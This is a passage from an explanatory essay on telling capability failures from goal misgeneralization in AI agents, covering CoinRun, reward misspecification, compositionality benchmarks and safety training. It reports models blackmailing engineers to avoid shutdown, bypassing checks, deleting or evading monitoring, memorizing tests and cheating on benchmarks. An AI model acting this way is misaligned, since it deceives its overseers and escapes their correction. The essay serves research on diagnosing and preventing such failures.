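The CoinRun agent may instead have failed to recognize the coin. In training, it only saw coins against the end wall, so it may have learned to recognize that whole scene and treated a coin on its own in mid-level as background. That would be a failure of perception, and it would seem odd to say that the agent had kept all its skills.

Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", and they still count this as goal misgeneralization. They roughly equate an agent's capabilities with its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal with its understanding of what earns reward, so failing to recognize that the coin earns reward falls under its goal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the same failure might not count as goal misgeneralization, because an agent that can't recognize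 a coin in a new place may not be capable of the intended task.

The invisible-coin test can't show whether an agent sees the coin and passes it by or never registers it, because in both cases the agent will behave the same whether or not the coin is visible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing whether an agent would change its behaviour if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, and applies this test to two CoinRun agents. The original agent doesn't adapt when the coin is guaranteed. An agent trained with coins in varied places does adapt, and no longer heads for the end of the level when a coin is right in front of it. This suggests that the original agent never intended to get the coin, but it leaves open whether the agent saw it.

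Looking inside a network can help distinguish a missing skill from a wrong goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. About halfway through the network, they found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels followed the cheese's position, including in parts of the maze where it had never been during training.

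To check that the agent used these channels, researchers replaced the activity in them with activity recorded from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Failing to see the cheese is therefore a poor explanation of why this agent sometimes ignored it.

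Saying that this agent pursues the corner is also too simple. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the corner and the cheese, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including how far the cheese was from the junction and from the corner. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the surroundings determine which one it follows. For instance, it was more likely to go for nearby cheese.

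The CoinRun agent may be different. Langosco and colleagues examined its critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the rest during training. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. This would be expected if the network did not detect the coin, but a network could also detect the coin and give it no value.

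Armstrong and colleagues' attempt to repair the agent gives some indirect evidence that it could have pursued the coin. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared images from the new levels with images from training and produced two guesses at the true reward, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right. A person only had to choose one. The agent then trained on the chosen guess for 100,000 more steps, one two-thousandth of its original training, and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. By the quick-tuning standard, this supports calling the original failure a wrong goal. But the extra training may also have taught the agent what a coin looks like away from the wall. The 2% of randomized levels in the earlier experiment may have done the same.

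### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Observers may disagree about which goal an agent is pursuing, even when it is clearly pursuing one. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level could be trying to move right or to reach the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, but its critic gave the highest value estimates just before the wall. The agent's policy and critic had learned different proxies for the intended goal, the coin.

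A test like this separates two candidate goals, but someone can always propose a third. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a tennis player who may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internals. That seems too strong for the permeable-wall test, which ruled out one of two specific hypotheses because they made different predictions. The point does apply to any claim to have found *the* goal of an agent.

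Shah and colleagues give a numerical example. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of cost, stops and night-time travel, with weights that fit those choices. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she likes cheap, direct, daytime flights. In the examples, though, she always chooses a direct night flight because the alternatives have a stop. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit the same choices perfectly, but they describe someone who enjoys expensive flights at night. An assistant that learns these weights will later pick the worst flight on the list for her, even though it can compare flights well and made no mistakes in training.

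A wrong belief can also look like a wrong goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly what each does for ordinary patients. Its new patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper constructs two internal models of the disease that agree on everything the system has seen but recommend opposite treatments for the new patients. The system would pursue the same outcome under either model. If it chose the worse treatment, a doctor could easily suspect a wrong goal when the cause was a wrong belief.

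They also prove that past behaviour can still rule out some choices, and that this is easier when the new condition was common in the old environment. The proof assumes that the system's choices are optimal according to its own model, which may not be true of real systems.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that hunger and fear explain much of what animals do, so observers can start with a good guess about an animal's goal and work backwards from its behaviour to its beliefs. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of the two fit the same output.

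It can also be unclear whether a language model's training feedback was correct. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative even when that is harmful. But the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first. If they preferred harmful answers to unhelpful ones, the model generalized correctly from bad feedback, which is not goal misgeneralization.

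Skill and goal are especially hard to tell apart in supervised learning. A game-playing agent makes many moves, so an observer can see it dodge an enemy and then run past a coin, whereas a classifier gives only a label. Shah and colleagues mention a classifier that learned from photos in which every wolf stood in snow, and then labeled any animal in snow a wolf. They describe its goal as detecting snow and its surviving capability as detecting image features, but one could equally say that it never learned to recognize wolves, which would be a missing skill. Langosco and colleagues raise a similar puzzle about adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly in ways that cause a classifier to mislabel them. Researchers disagree about whether these expose bugs in the classifier or its use of real but unintended features.

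### When a wrong move follows from a wrong map

More recent work has tried to include beliefs in the measurement. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes towards a marked square. The model received a full text map at every step, so it had nothing to remember or discover. It made more wrong moves in larger mazes and mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference.

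A wrong move could mean that the model had lost track of the maze or that it was not really heading for the goal, and behaviour alone can't show which. To separate these, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the language model's internal activity. The reconstructions labelled roughly 70 to 75% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal near its true position, but they were vague about walls. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map were accurate. The researchers attribute these errors to a problem of capability, in which the model pursued the right goal using a faulty picture of the maze.

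The figure is probably too high, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is correct, so some wrong moves will fit a faulty map by luck. The model's moves also matched the true maze more often than they matched the reconstructed one, which suggests that the probe missed things the model had represented. Editing the model's internal activity at a single layer had no effect on its moves. The method still improves on counting wrong moves, because it offers evidence about which of two causes produced a particular error.

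The same model also tended to pick up keys it didn't need. In mazes where it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless, and the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves in these mazes, 75% were towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67.3% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical maze without the key (71.4% against 75.5%). They conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. If so, this failure is similar to the key-collecting agent's, though milder, and a faulty map does not explain it.

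Some failures involve both a wrong goal and a missing skill. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies agents that plan by imagining situations and then trying to bring them about. Such an agent may imagine something impossible and persistently pursue it. From outside, this looks like a wrong goal, but the agent also lacks a skill, because a competent planner would have judged the target unreachable and rejected it. The agent that chased the pictures of keys in the corner of its screen did not plan in this way, but its failure is just as hard to classify. It had the wrong goal because it pursued keys it didn't need, and it also failed to tell a key in the maze from a picture of one it already had.

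## Why does it matter which kind of failure it is?

An agent that chases pictures of keys needs fixing whatever anyone calls the failure, so the labels may seem academic. They matter because the cause that developers believe in determines what they do next. The argument for careful diagnosis goes roughly like this:

1. Failures with different causes can produce the same bad result.
2. A remedy that works for one cause may do nothing about another, or make it worse.
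3. Developers choose the remedy that suits the cause they believe in.
4. They may not notice that they chose wrongly, because a remedy can improve a test score without removing the cause.

A wrong diagnosis can therefore leave a system more dangerous than before and its developers more confident in it. The three-digit sums showed that one score can have several causes, but the argument also needs evidence that a remedy can backfire and that developers can fail to notice. If they could always see a wrong remedy failing, they would try another, and the wrong diagnosis would mostly just delay them.

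### Better plans for the wrong goal

To explain how a remedy can backfire, Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans using two learned models. The world model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), gives the probability of each state, given the previous state and the agent's action. The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts the reward in each state. The agent uses the world model to predict where many possible sequences of actions would lead, scores the results with the reward model, and acts on the best-scoring plan.

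Suppose such an agent controls a delivery robot. If its world model underestimates how far the robot slides on wet floors, the robot will crash. More experience of wet floors should reduce this incompetence by improving the model's predictions. But suppose the reward model has learned to reward speed, because in training the fastest deliveries were also the ones that arrived intact. Improving the world model will then make the robot better at pursuing the wrong goal. It will find faster routes over rougher ground and break more parcels.

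Few agents separate the two models this clearly. Ngo and colleagues give the example to aid intuition, and say it is an open question to what extent a single network plans this way internally.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) show in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that extra capability can do harm in practice. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations, then varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their networks. In five of the nine cases, greater capability led to a lower true reward.

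In one of the five cases, the agent controlled some of the cars on a highway and earned reward for high average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Agents with smaller networks let their cars merge from the slip road, which slowed the traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars before the merge. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped cars made no progress. In four of the five cases the change in behaviour was sudden, so tests on a slightly weaker agent would have given little warning.

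The other four cases showed no such drop. In the video game Riverraid, for example, agents earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points, which was the true goal. Pan and colleagues used rewards that were wrong from the start, whereas in goal misgeneralization the agent learns a wrong goal from correct rewards. Still, once an agent is pursuing a wrong goal, where that goal came from probably doesn't change how extra skill affects the outcome.

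Sometimes making a model more skilled is the right remedy. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see the tests of individual features but not the tests that combined features. The researchers treated the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking, or scoring well in ways the developers did not intend. All the models did almost equally well on the visible tests, and stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, though the gaps never reached zero.

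Either missing skills or wrong generalization can cause this kind of gap. A model that builds each feature properly but can't make them work together will fail the hidden tests without gaming anything, and a more skilled model should do better. But one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs. Calling both reward hacking hides a difference that developers need to know about.

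A lack of skill can also hide bad behaviour. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks that contain planted shortcuts. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest cheating rate of the seven agents, at 20.8%, but 99 of its 178 judged runs produced no experiments at all. In the other 79, the rate was 46.8%. A developer who took the low overall rate as a sign of honesty and trained the model to finish more tasks could end up with more cheating.

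Training on more varied examples can help with both broken skills and wrong goals, but developers need the diagnosis to know what to vary. The CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues trained saw many different levels, but the coin's position never varied. A developer who thought the agent was bad at jumping would have added more pits instead of moving the coin.

Shah and colleagues point out that developers can't anticipate every difference that will matter. They suggest another remedy for wrong goals, which is to keep several rules that all fit the training data and ask a person whenever the rules disagree. But a system that acts only when all the rules agree may ask so often that it is of little use.

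### Is a competent failure more dangerous?

Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than a loss of skill. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states". Shah and colleagues make the same point about their sphere-visiting agent and its misleading partner.

Another of their agents earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were standing. At first it acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually about ten trees. As it got better at chopping, it cleared every tree in most of its simulated worlds, and for a long time it earned almost nothing. Eventually it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that cleared land stayed bare, the agent still cut down every tree and could never recover.

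Shah and colleagues count this as a wrong goal. While the agent was still bad at chopping, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both required it to improve. One could also argue that it hadn't learned how trees grow back. On either reading, the agent did the damage as it got better at chopping.

More capable systems could harm other people. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for Alice, when it should have learned to arrange meetings wherever she prefers. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, it tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. An assistant that was worse at persuasion would do less harm.

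Incompetence can be very harmful too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs a power grid without knowing that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. The paper calls this a mistake, as opposed to misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. It uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned bias, so its categories don't quite match the distinction between skills and goals.

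They nevertheless judge that mistakes are significantly less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. But by "severe" they mean enough to significantly harm humanity, which they acknowledge is a very high bar. Their judgement therefore doesn't cover smaller harms such as power cuts.

Which failure is more dangerous depends largely on how capable the agent is. A grid operator makes fewer mistakes as it improves, but if its goal is wrong, it can also do more damage. Langosco and colleagues' argument that wrong goals are the greater danger is therefore stronger for more capable agents. For a weak agent in a critical job, incompetence may well be more dangerous.

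Another reply is that developers would probably notice a badly wrong goal before release. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, discusses a system that learned to classify tumours as malignant when the photograph included a ruler. The system is arguably competent at detecting rulers, but on more varied photographs it is just bad at diagnosing cancer. Hadshar argues that systems with very wrong goals are unlikely to be deployed if those goals also make them fail at their task.

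That is reassuring only if the developers test on photographs where rulers and malignancy don't go together, because the system would look excellent on photographs like those in training. The reply is also weaker for an agent that can tell when it is being tested, since it could behave well until its release.

### A filter for a confused agent

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), a post about investigating AI misbehaviour, describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter should be enough. The filter would recognize destructive commands by their wording and block them until a person approves. But if the model was deliberately subverting oversight, it will find a way round the filter, for example by overwriting the file if the filter only looks for deletions.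 The company would then need stronger and more expensive protection, but it could wrongly conclude that it didn't because the filter wasn't blocking anything.

A company can also make the opposite error and treat every accident as subversion. It will then spend resources on protection it doesn't need, and may make its model less useful. The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations. It also warns that sensational reports make people less likely to believe a real case later.

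But confusion and subversion may not be the only possibilities. In one of the post's examples, an automatic check blocked Kimi K2 Thinking from submitting its code until it had fixed a large number of errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check against its instructions. The investigators concluded that it was avoiding the work, and found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly acting against the developer's wishes. So a simple filter may fail even against an agent that isn't trying to escape oversight.

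Some safeguards work under either diagnosis. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and enforcing those limits outside the model. An agent that can't access the monitoring code can't delete it, whether it lacks a skill or has generalized wrongly. Such limits are probably the best argument that diagnosis doesn't always have to come first. But some useful jobs require broad permissions, and for those the company still has to find out why the agent misbehaved.

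### Safety training that stops short

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things, can fail to carry over to new settings. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, observed that language models learned their skills from much more varied text than their safety training covered. A model could therefore understand and carry out a request that it would have refused in plain words, if the request came in a form that safety training had missed. They called this mismatched generalization, and their tests on leading models of the time supported the explanation.

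If evaluators had mistaken this for a general lack of ability, they might have recommended a larger model. Wei and colleagues warned that scaling up could make the problem worse unless safety training expanded too, because a larger model may have skills in even more areas that the training didn't cover.

A similar gap appeared more recently, when developers began using chat models as agents. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from other parts of the training, or the safety training might not have covered situations like these.

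They concluded that the gap in coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training was ordinary chat without tools. When they improved the safety data, behaviour improved, and further reinforcement learning didn't undo the gains. If reinforcement learning were causing the problem, one would expect it to have undone them.

A wrong remedy can go unnoticed because it improves results on the test. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, all showing an assistant that behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, it fell to 3%, but training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader assessment. They call this kind of remedy risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

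A different set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma instead of facing one itself, achieved the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did better on the broader assessment. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that adding tool descriptions to the chat exercises also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

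Safety training can also be fairly durable once it covers the right setting. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents trained first for safety, on tasks with simulated tools, and then for helpfulness. They kept 84% of the safety gains, although the researchers had expected them to lose most of them. But new gaps keep appearing. In July 2026, after substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic reported concerning behaviour in other simulated deployments.

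### Matching the remedy to the failure

The fitting remedies below are starting points, since a real system may need several of them at once.

| Kind of failure | Fitting remedy | Effect of a wrong remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability deficit | Teach the missing skill; until then, keep the system out of critical jobs | Correcting its goal leaves it just as incompetent |
| Capability misgeneralization | Practise the skill in more varied conditions | More practice in familiar conditions may raise the usual score but leave the skill fragile |
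| Goal misgeneralization | Train on cases where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour | More skill can make the system better at pursuing the wrong goal |
| Safety training that doesn't reach a new setting | Broaden the safety training | More general skill can widen the gap; training on the test can hide it |
| Deliberate subversion | Restrict access and monitor the system as if it were untrustworthy | A simple filter gives false reassurance |
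| Test artefact | Correct the test | Retraining wastes effort on a skill the model already has |

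## How well should a model that has every part do on the whole?

The coding agents in *SpecBench* could pass tests of single features and still fail tests that combined them. Some drop in score is unavoidable, because one broken feature is enough to fail a combined test. To call the rest of the drop a composition failure, an evaluator has to predict the combined score from the component skills alone and show that the model scored lower.

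Occasionally the prediction is obvious. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 questions that each chain two facts, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. A model must get from the tower to France (the first hop) and from France to Paris (the second hop). Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered all 20 first hops and all 20 second hops correctly as separate questions, but only 12 of the 20 combined questions. Weak components can't explain the eight it missed. Two other small models answered 12 and 11 of the combined questions correctly, and between them they got only one separate hop wrong.

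The wording explains a little of this. When Yavuz rephrased the combined questions, Qwen3-1.7B got 14 right, including the 12 it got right before, and got the other six wrong with both wordings.

Most models also miss some of the parts. The prediction then depends on how the evaluator puts the component scores together.

### Four predictions for one score

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 61 language models on questions that combine a commonsense choice with one arithmetic operation. One question lists the tools in a garage, with the number of each, and asks how many belong in a cabinet for electrical equipment. The researchers also tested each part separately. The commonsense part asks which tools are electrical, and the arithmetic part names those tools and asks for the total.

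Qwen3 14B got 93.3% of the commonsense parts and 94.4% of the arithmetic parts right. There are at least four ways to turn such results into a prediction for the combined questions:

| Baseline | Prediction | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the component scores | 93.9% | The combined test gives equal marks for each part, and failing one part costs nothing on the others |
| Lowest component score | 93.3% | Errors overlap completely, so the weakest component fails wherever any other does |
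| Product of the component scores | 88.1% | Errors on different parts are unrelated, and each part is as hard in the combined task as alone |
| Share of items with every part correct | 88.9% | Whatever the model gets right alone, it can also get right in the combined task |

The model's actual score was 60.6%, which is about 28 to 33 points too low by any of these baselines.

The mean of the part scores is a poor prediction for an all-or-nothing task because it can be higher than any possible joint score. If a model gets one part right on a share A of the items and the other part right on a share B, it gets both right on at most the smaller of A and B, and on at least A + B − 1, or zero if that is negative. *IBBench-Light* (2026) gives the example of scores of 95% and 40%, which have a mean of 67.5% but allow a joint score of only 35% to 40%.

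If Qwen3 14B's errors on the two parts never fell on the same question, it would still get both parts right on 87.8% of the questions. This is the lower limit, so no pattern of overlap between the errors brings the prediction close to 60.6%.

The lowest component score limits the score on the whole task only if the model needs every part to reach the answer. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a model scored higher on the whole than on a part. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered a squaring question 38% of the time and a question that required adding and then squaring 50% of the time.

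Zhang and colleagues propose the product as a rule that an ideal reasoning model should follow on unrelated questions. Accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 should give 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for both together. In practice errors are often related, since a question about an obscure subject may be hard at every step. For two parts, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out, the correction is exactly the covariance between the two successes:

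P(both right) = P(first right) × P(second right) + Cov(first right, second right)

The covariance is positive when a model tends to get the parts right on the same items, and the product of the part accuracies then underestimates accuracy on the whole. The difference is only 0.7 points for Qwen3 14B, but it can be much larger with more parts. With ten parts at 90% accuracy each, the expected accuracy on the whole is 35% if the errors are independent and 90% if they all fall on the same items.

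The product is also wrong if a part gets harder inside the combined task. Zhang and colleagues tested this by joining maths problems from different subjects into 250 pairs. They conclude that most current reasoning models lack compositionality, which covers both the product rule and a similar rule for how long a model reasons.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that eight reasoning models, on average, got both answers right in only 8.2% of first attempts on the same pairs. But some of the shortfall on such a test may come from how the test is set up. In Liu and colleagues' own runs, both answers had to fit within 10,240 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), while a model solving the problems in stages had 10,240 tokens for each.

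Scoring a model on repeated attempts can also make it seem to fail at combining skills when it doesn't. Suppose a model solves each of two unrelated problems half the time and gets four attempts. It has a 94% chance of solving a given problem at least once, so an evaluator who multiplies the two scores predicts 88% for the pair. But a single attempt solves both problems only a quarter of the time, so the chance that at least one of four attempts solves both is 68%. The entire 20-point gap arises because both problems must be solved in the same attempt.

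### The compositionality gap

Counting only the items on which every part was correct avoids having to guess how errors overlap. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues used this approach to test the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed combined questions whose separate hops they could answer. The researchers called this the compositionality gap, which is usually defined as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it gets right. For Qwen3-1.7B on Yavuz's questions, the gap is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

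Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models. One of their tasks was to give the birth year of a book's author, and another was to add 100 to a number and then double it.

| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
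| DeepSeek-V3, then the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o, then the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed with size, and Llama 3's gap was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages don't show how well the best models do now. Khandelwal and Pavlick chose a prompt with ten solved examples and no instructions because it suited their study of the models' internals. A fuller prompt might have given different gaps.

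The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Alazraki and colleagues found that, on their own questions, the 61 models could typically solve both parts in nearly 75% of cases, but the median score on the combined questions was 42%. They found little or no gap on two older benchmarks, one of factual questions and one of arithmetic. Models failed there mainly because they had missed a part.

People showed no gap on the AgentCoMa questions. Non-experts got both parts right for 78.9% of the questions and the combined version right for 82.8%. The second figure could be higher partly because nobody answered both a combined question and its parts.

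Alazraki and colleagues calculate the gap by subtraction. Qwen3 14B got both parts right on 160 of the 180 questions and the combined version right on 109, a gap of 28.3 points. The gap is usually calculated as the share of questions that the model fails in combined form after getting both parts right. That gives a larger number, at least 51 of 160, or 32%, and more if the model got some combined questions right after missing a part. Gaps from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers calculate them the same way.

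### Which items count

Restricting the test to items whose parts a model has solved can reverse a ranking. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) gave language models written instructions for a robot, such as to inspect exactly two named objects and exclude a third. Their measure, conditional composition success, is the share of combined instructions a model gets right, counting only those for which it got every part right. It equals one minus the compositionality gap.

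| Model | Single constraints | Combined instructions | Conditional composition success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 99.4% | 94.9% | 81.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.8% | 83.6% | 61.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87.8% | 82.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 64.5% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-7B did worst on the combined instructions but has a perfect conditional score. It got only 5% right on instructions that told the robot to leave out one object and forbade it to touch another. Those failures don't lower its conditional score, because the model had also failed at least one of the parts. When a model is weak on the parts, its conditional score covers only the items that are easiest for it, so the score means little without the number of items included. GLM-5's conditional score is lower than its ordinary one, probably because the conditional score counts whole families of reworded instructions, and a single error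 makes the whole family count as failed.

A single correct answer to a part may also be luck. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore used two filters before testing whether models could compare or order historical events. A model had to answer correctly and consistently about each event under several rewordings, and answer each sub-question correctly on its own. Without the rewording check, failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 points higher. Depending on the model, 15 to 44% of the items that passed the sub-question filter involved a fact the model didn't reliably know.

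Large differences remained after both filters. The simplest questions asked which of two events more than 50 years apart came first. Three models had almost equally stable knowledge, at 88 to 90%, but failed 0%, 12% and 47% of these questions. Differences in knowledge can hardly explain that, though each figure is based on only 17 to 25 items.

Strict filters can leave too few items to analyze. For models that had only been through basic text prediction, fewer than five items passed at every level of difficulty, so Yu and colleagues could say almost nothing about how those models combine facts. The filters also can't remove every other cause of failure. The researchers examined all 251 remaining failures and attributed 28% to scoring or format.

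### Robots that know each move

In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this question on two physical robots, one with a single arm and one with two. They ran 2,700 trials of five policies, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. On each robot, the policies learned 15 simple tasks from 100 human demonstrations per task, then attempted 12 combined tasks that were not in the demonstrations. For example, "Pick up exactly two red cubes and place them into the basket" combines picking and placing with colour and counting.

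Each task has a few score points, such as choosing the right object and reaching the target. The process success rate (PSR) is the average fraction of these points that a policy earns. The atomic score (AS) for a combined task is the mean PSR of its components when the policy performs them separately. From these two numbers Wu and colleagues calculate the Compositional Failure Share:

CFS = max(0, AS − PSR) / (1 − PSR)

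The denominator is everything the policy lost on the combined task, and the numerator is the part of that loss left over after allowing for weak components. Pi0.5, the strongest policy, had an AS of 83.3% and a PSR of 30.4% on the single-arm robot. These averages give (0.833 − 0.304) / (1 − 0.304), or 76%. Wu and colleagues report 73.7% because they calculate the share for each task and then average.

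Either figure makes composition look like the main problem. But the allowance for weak components is their mean, and ten of the 12 single-arm tasks need three components. Three skills that each work 83.3% of the time, with unrelated failures, all work together only 0.833³ = 57.8% of the time. With that prediction, the share falls to (0.578 − 0.304) / (1 − 0.304), or about 39%. The same reworking changes the picture even more for the other policies, again using the single-arm averages:

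| Policy | AS | PSR on combined tasks | Share blamed on composition, mean baseline | Share blamed on composition, product of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 83.3% | 30.4% | 76% | 39% |
| Motus | 69.3% | 26.5% | 58% | 9% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 66.3% | 11.6% | 62% | 20% |
| LingBot-VLA | 60.3% | 12.1% | 55% | 11% |
| SmolVLA | 33.3% | 6.6% | 29% | 0% |

Neither baseline is exact, because PSR gives partial credit. A robot that picks the right cube and then drops it keeps some of its points, so the product of such scores isn't a probability. The mean would be correct if each point depended on a single skill and a mistake never affected later points, but a robot that fails to grasp a cup can't earn the points for pouring from it. The best prediction is probably between the product and the mean.

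Full success, with no partial credit, is easier to interpret. Pi0.5 fully completed 46.2% of trials on single movements and 94.3% of trials on single instruction skills, such as recognizing a colour or counting. For a task with one movement and two instruction skills, multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 0.462 × 0.943 × 0.943, or 41%. Even if no two parts ever failed in the same trial, the prediction would be about 35%. Pi0.5 fully completed 15.8% of the combined tasks.

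These are averages over slightly different mixes of skills, but the shortfall is too large for that to matter much. The product may even be a little low, because the instruction tests all involved picking things up, so it counts pick-up failures more than once. There is therefore good evidence that Pi0.5 has trouble combining skills. SmolVLA's weak component skills are enough to explain its failures.

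### When the shortfall looks like a lack of effort

If an evaluator knows how errors in the parts affect the result, a simulation can give a better prediction than a product. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) used simulations to test whether language models fully use their skills. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height, so a careful model measures each block many times.

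The prediction takes several steps:

1. The model estimates the height of a single block, with no other task, and the researchers record its errors over many trials.
2. The simulation takes the true heights of a set of blocks and adds one of the recorded errors, drawn at random, to each.
3. It picks the two blocks that now seem tallest and notes their true combined height.
4. After 10,000 repetitions, the average shows how tall the model's towers should be if it measures as well as it did in the first step.

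The researchers then compare this prediction with the model's actual towers and with towers of randomly chosen blocks:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

Two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 cm. If the simulation predicts 17 cm and the model's towers average 16 cm, the model scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1, because the prediction already accounts for its measurement errors. A score above 1 would mean the separate test had underestimated the model's skill.

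Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most scored below 1 on the tower task and on a longer task that required measuring, planning and building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored so close to 1 that the shortfall may be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then went ahead with a poor arrangement.

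They interpret the shortfall as weak goal-directedness, meaning a weak tendency to use available skills and resources for the goal in the prompt. This is fairly convincing for Gemini 1.5 Pro, since the model had stated the better plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers improved when the system prompt urged it to "really go for it" and got worse when the prompt said its answer didn't matter, which shouldn't happen if the shortfall came only from a missing skill. But even with encouragement, its towers stayed well below the predicted height.

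A low score doesn't mean that a model has no goal or is pursuing a harmful one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times. In that case, the model may be pursuing both the stated goal and another one.

### A skill that nobody tested

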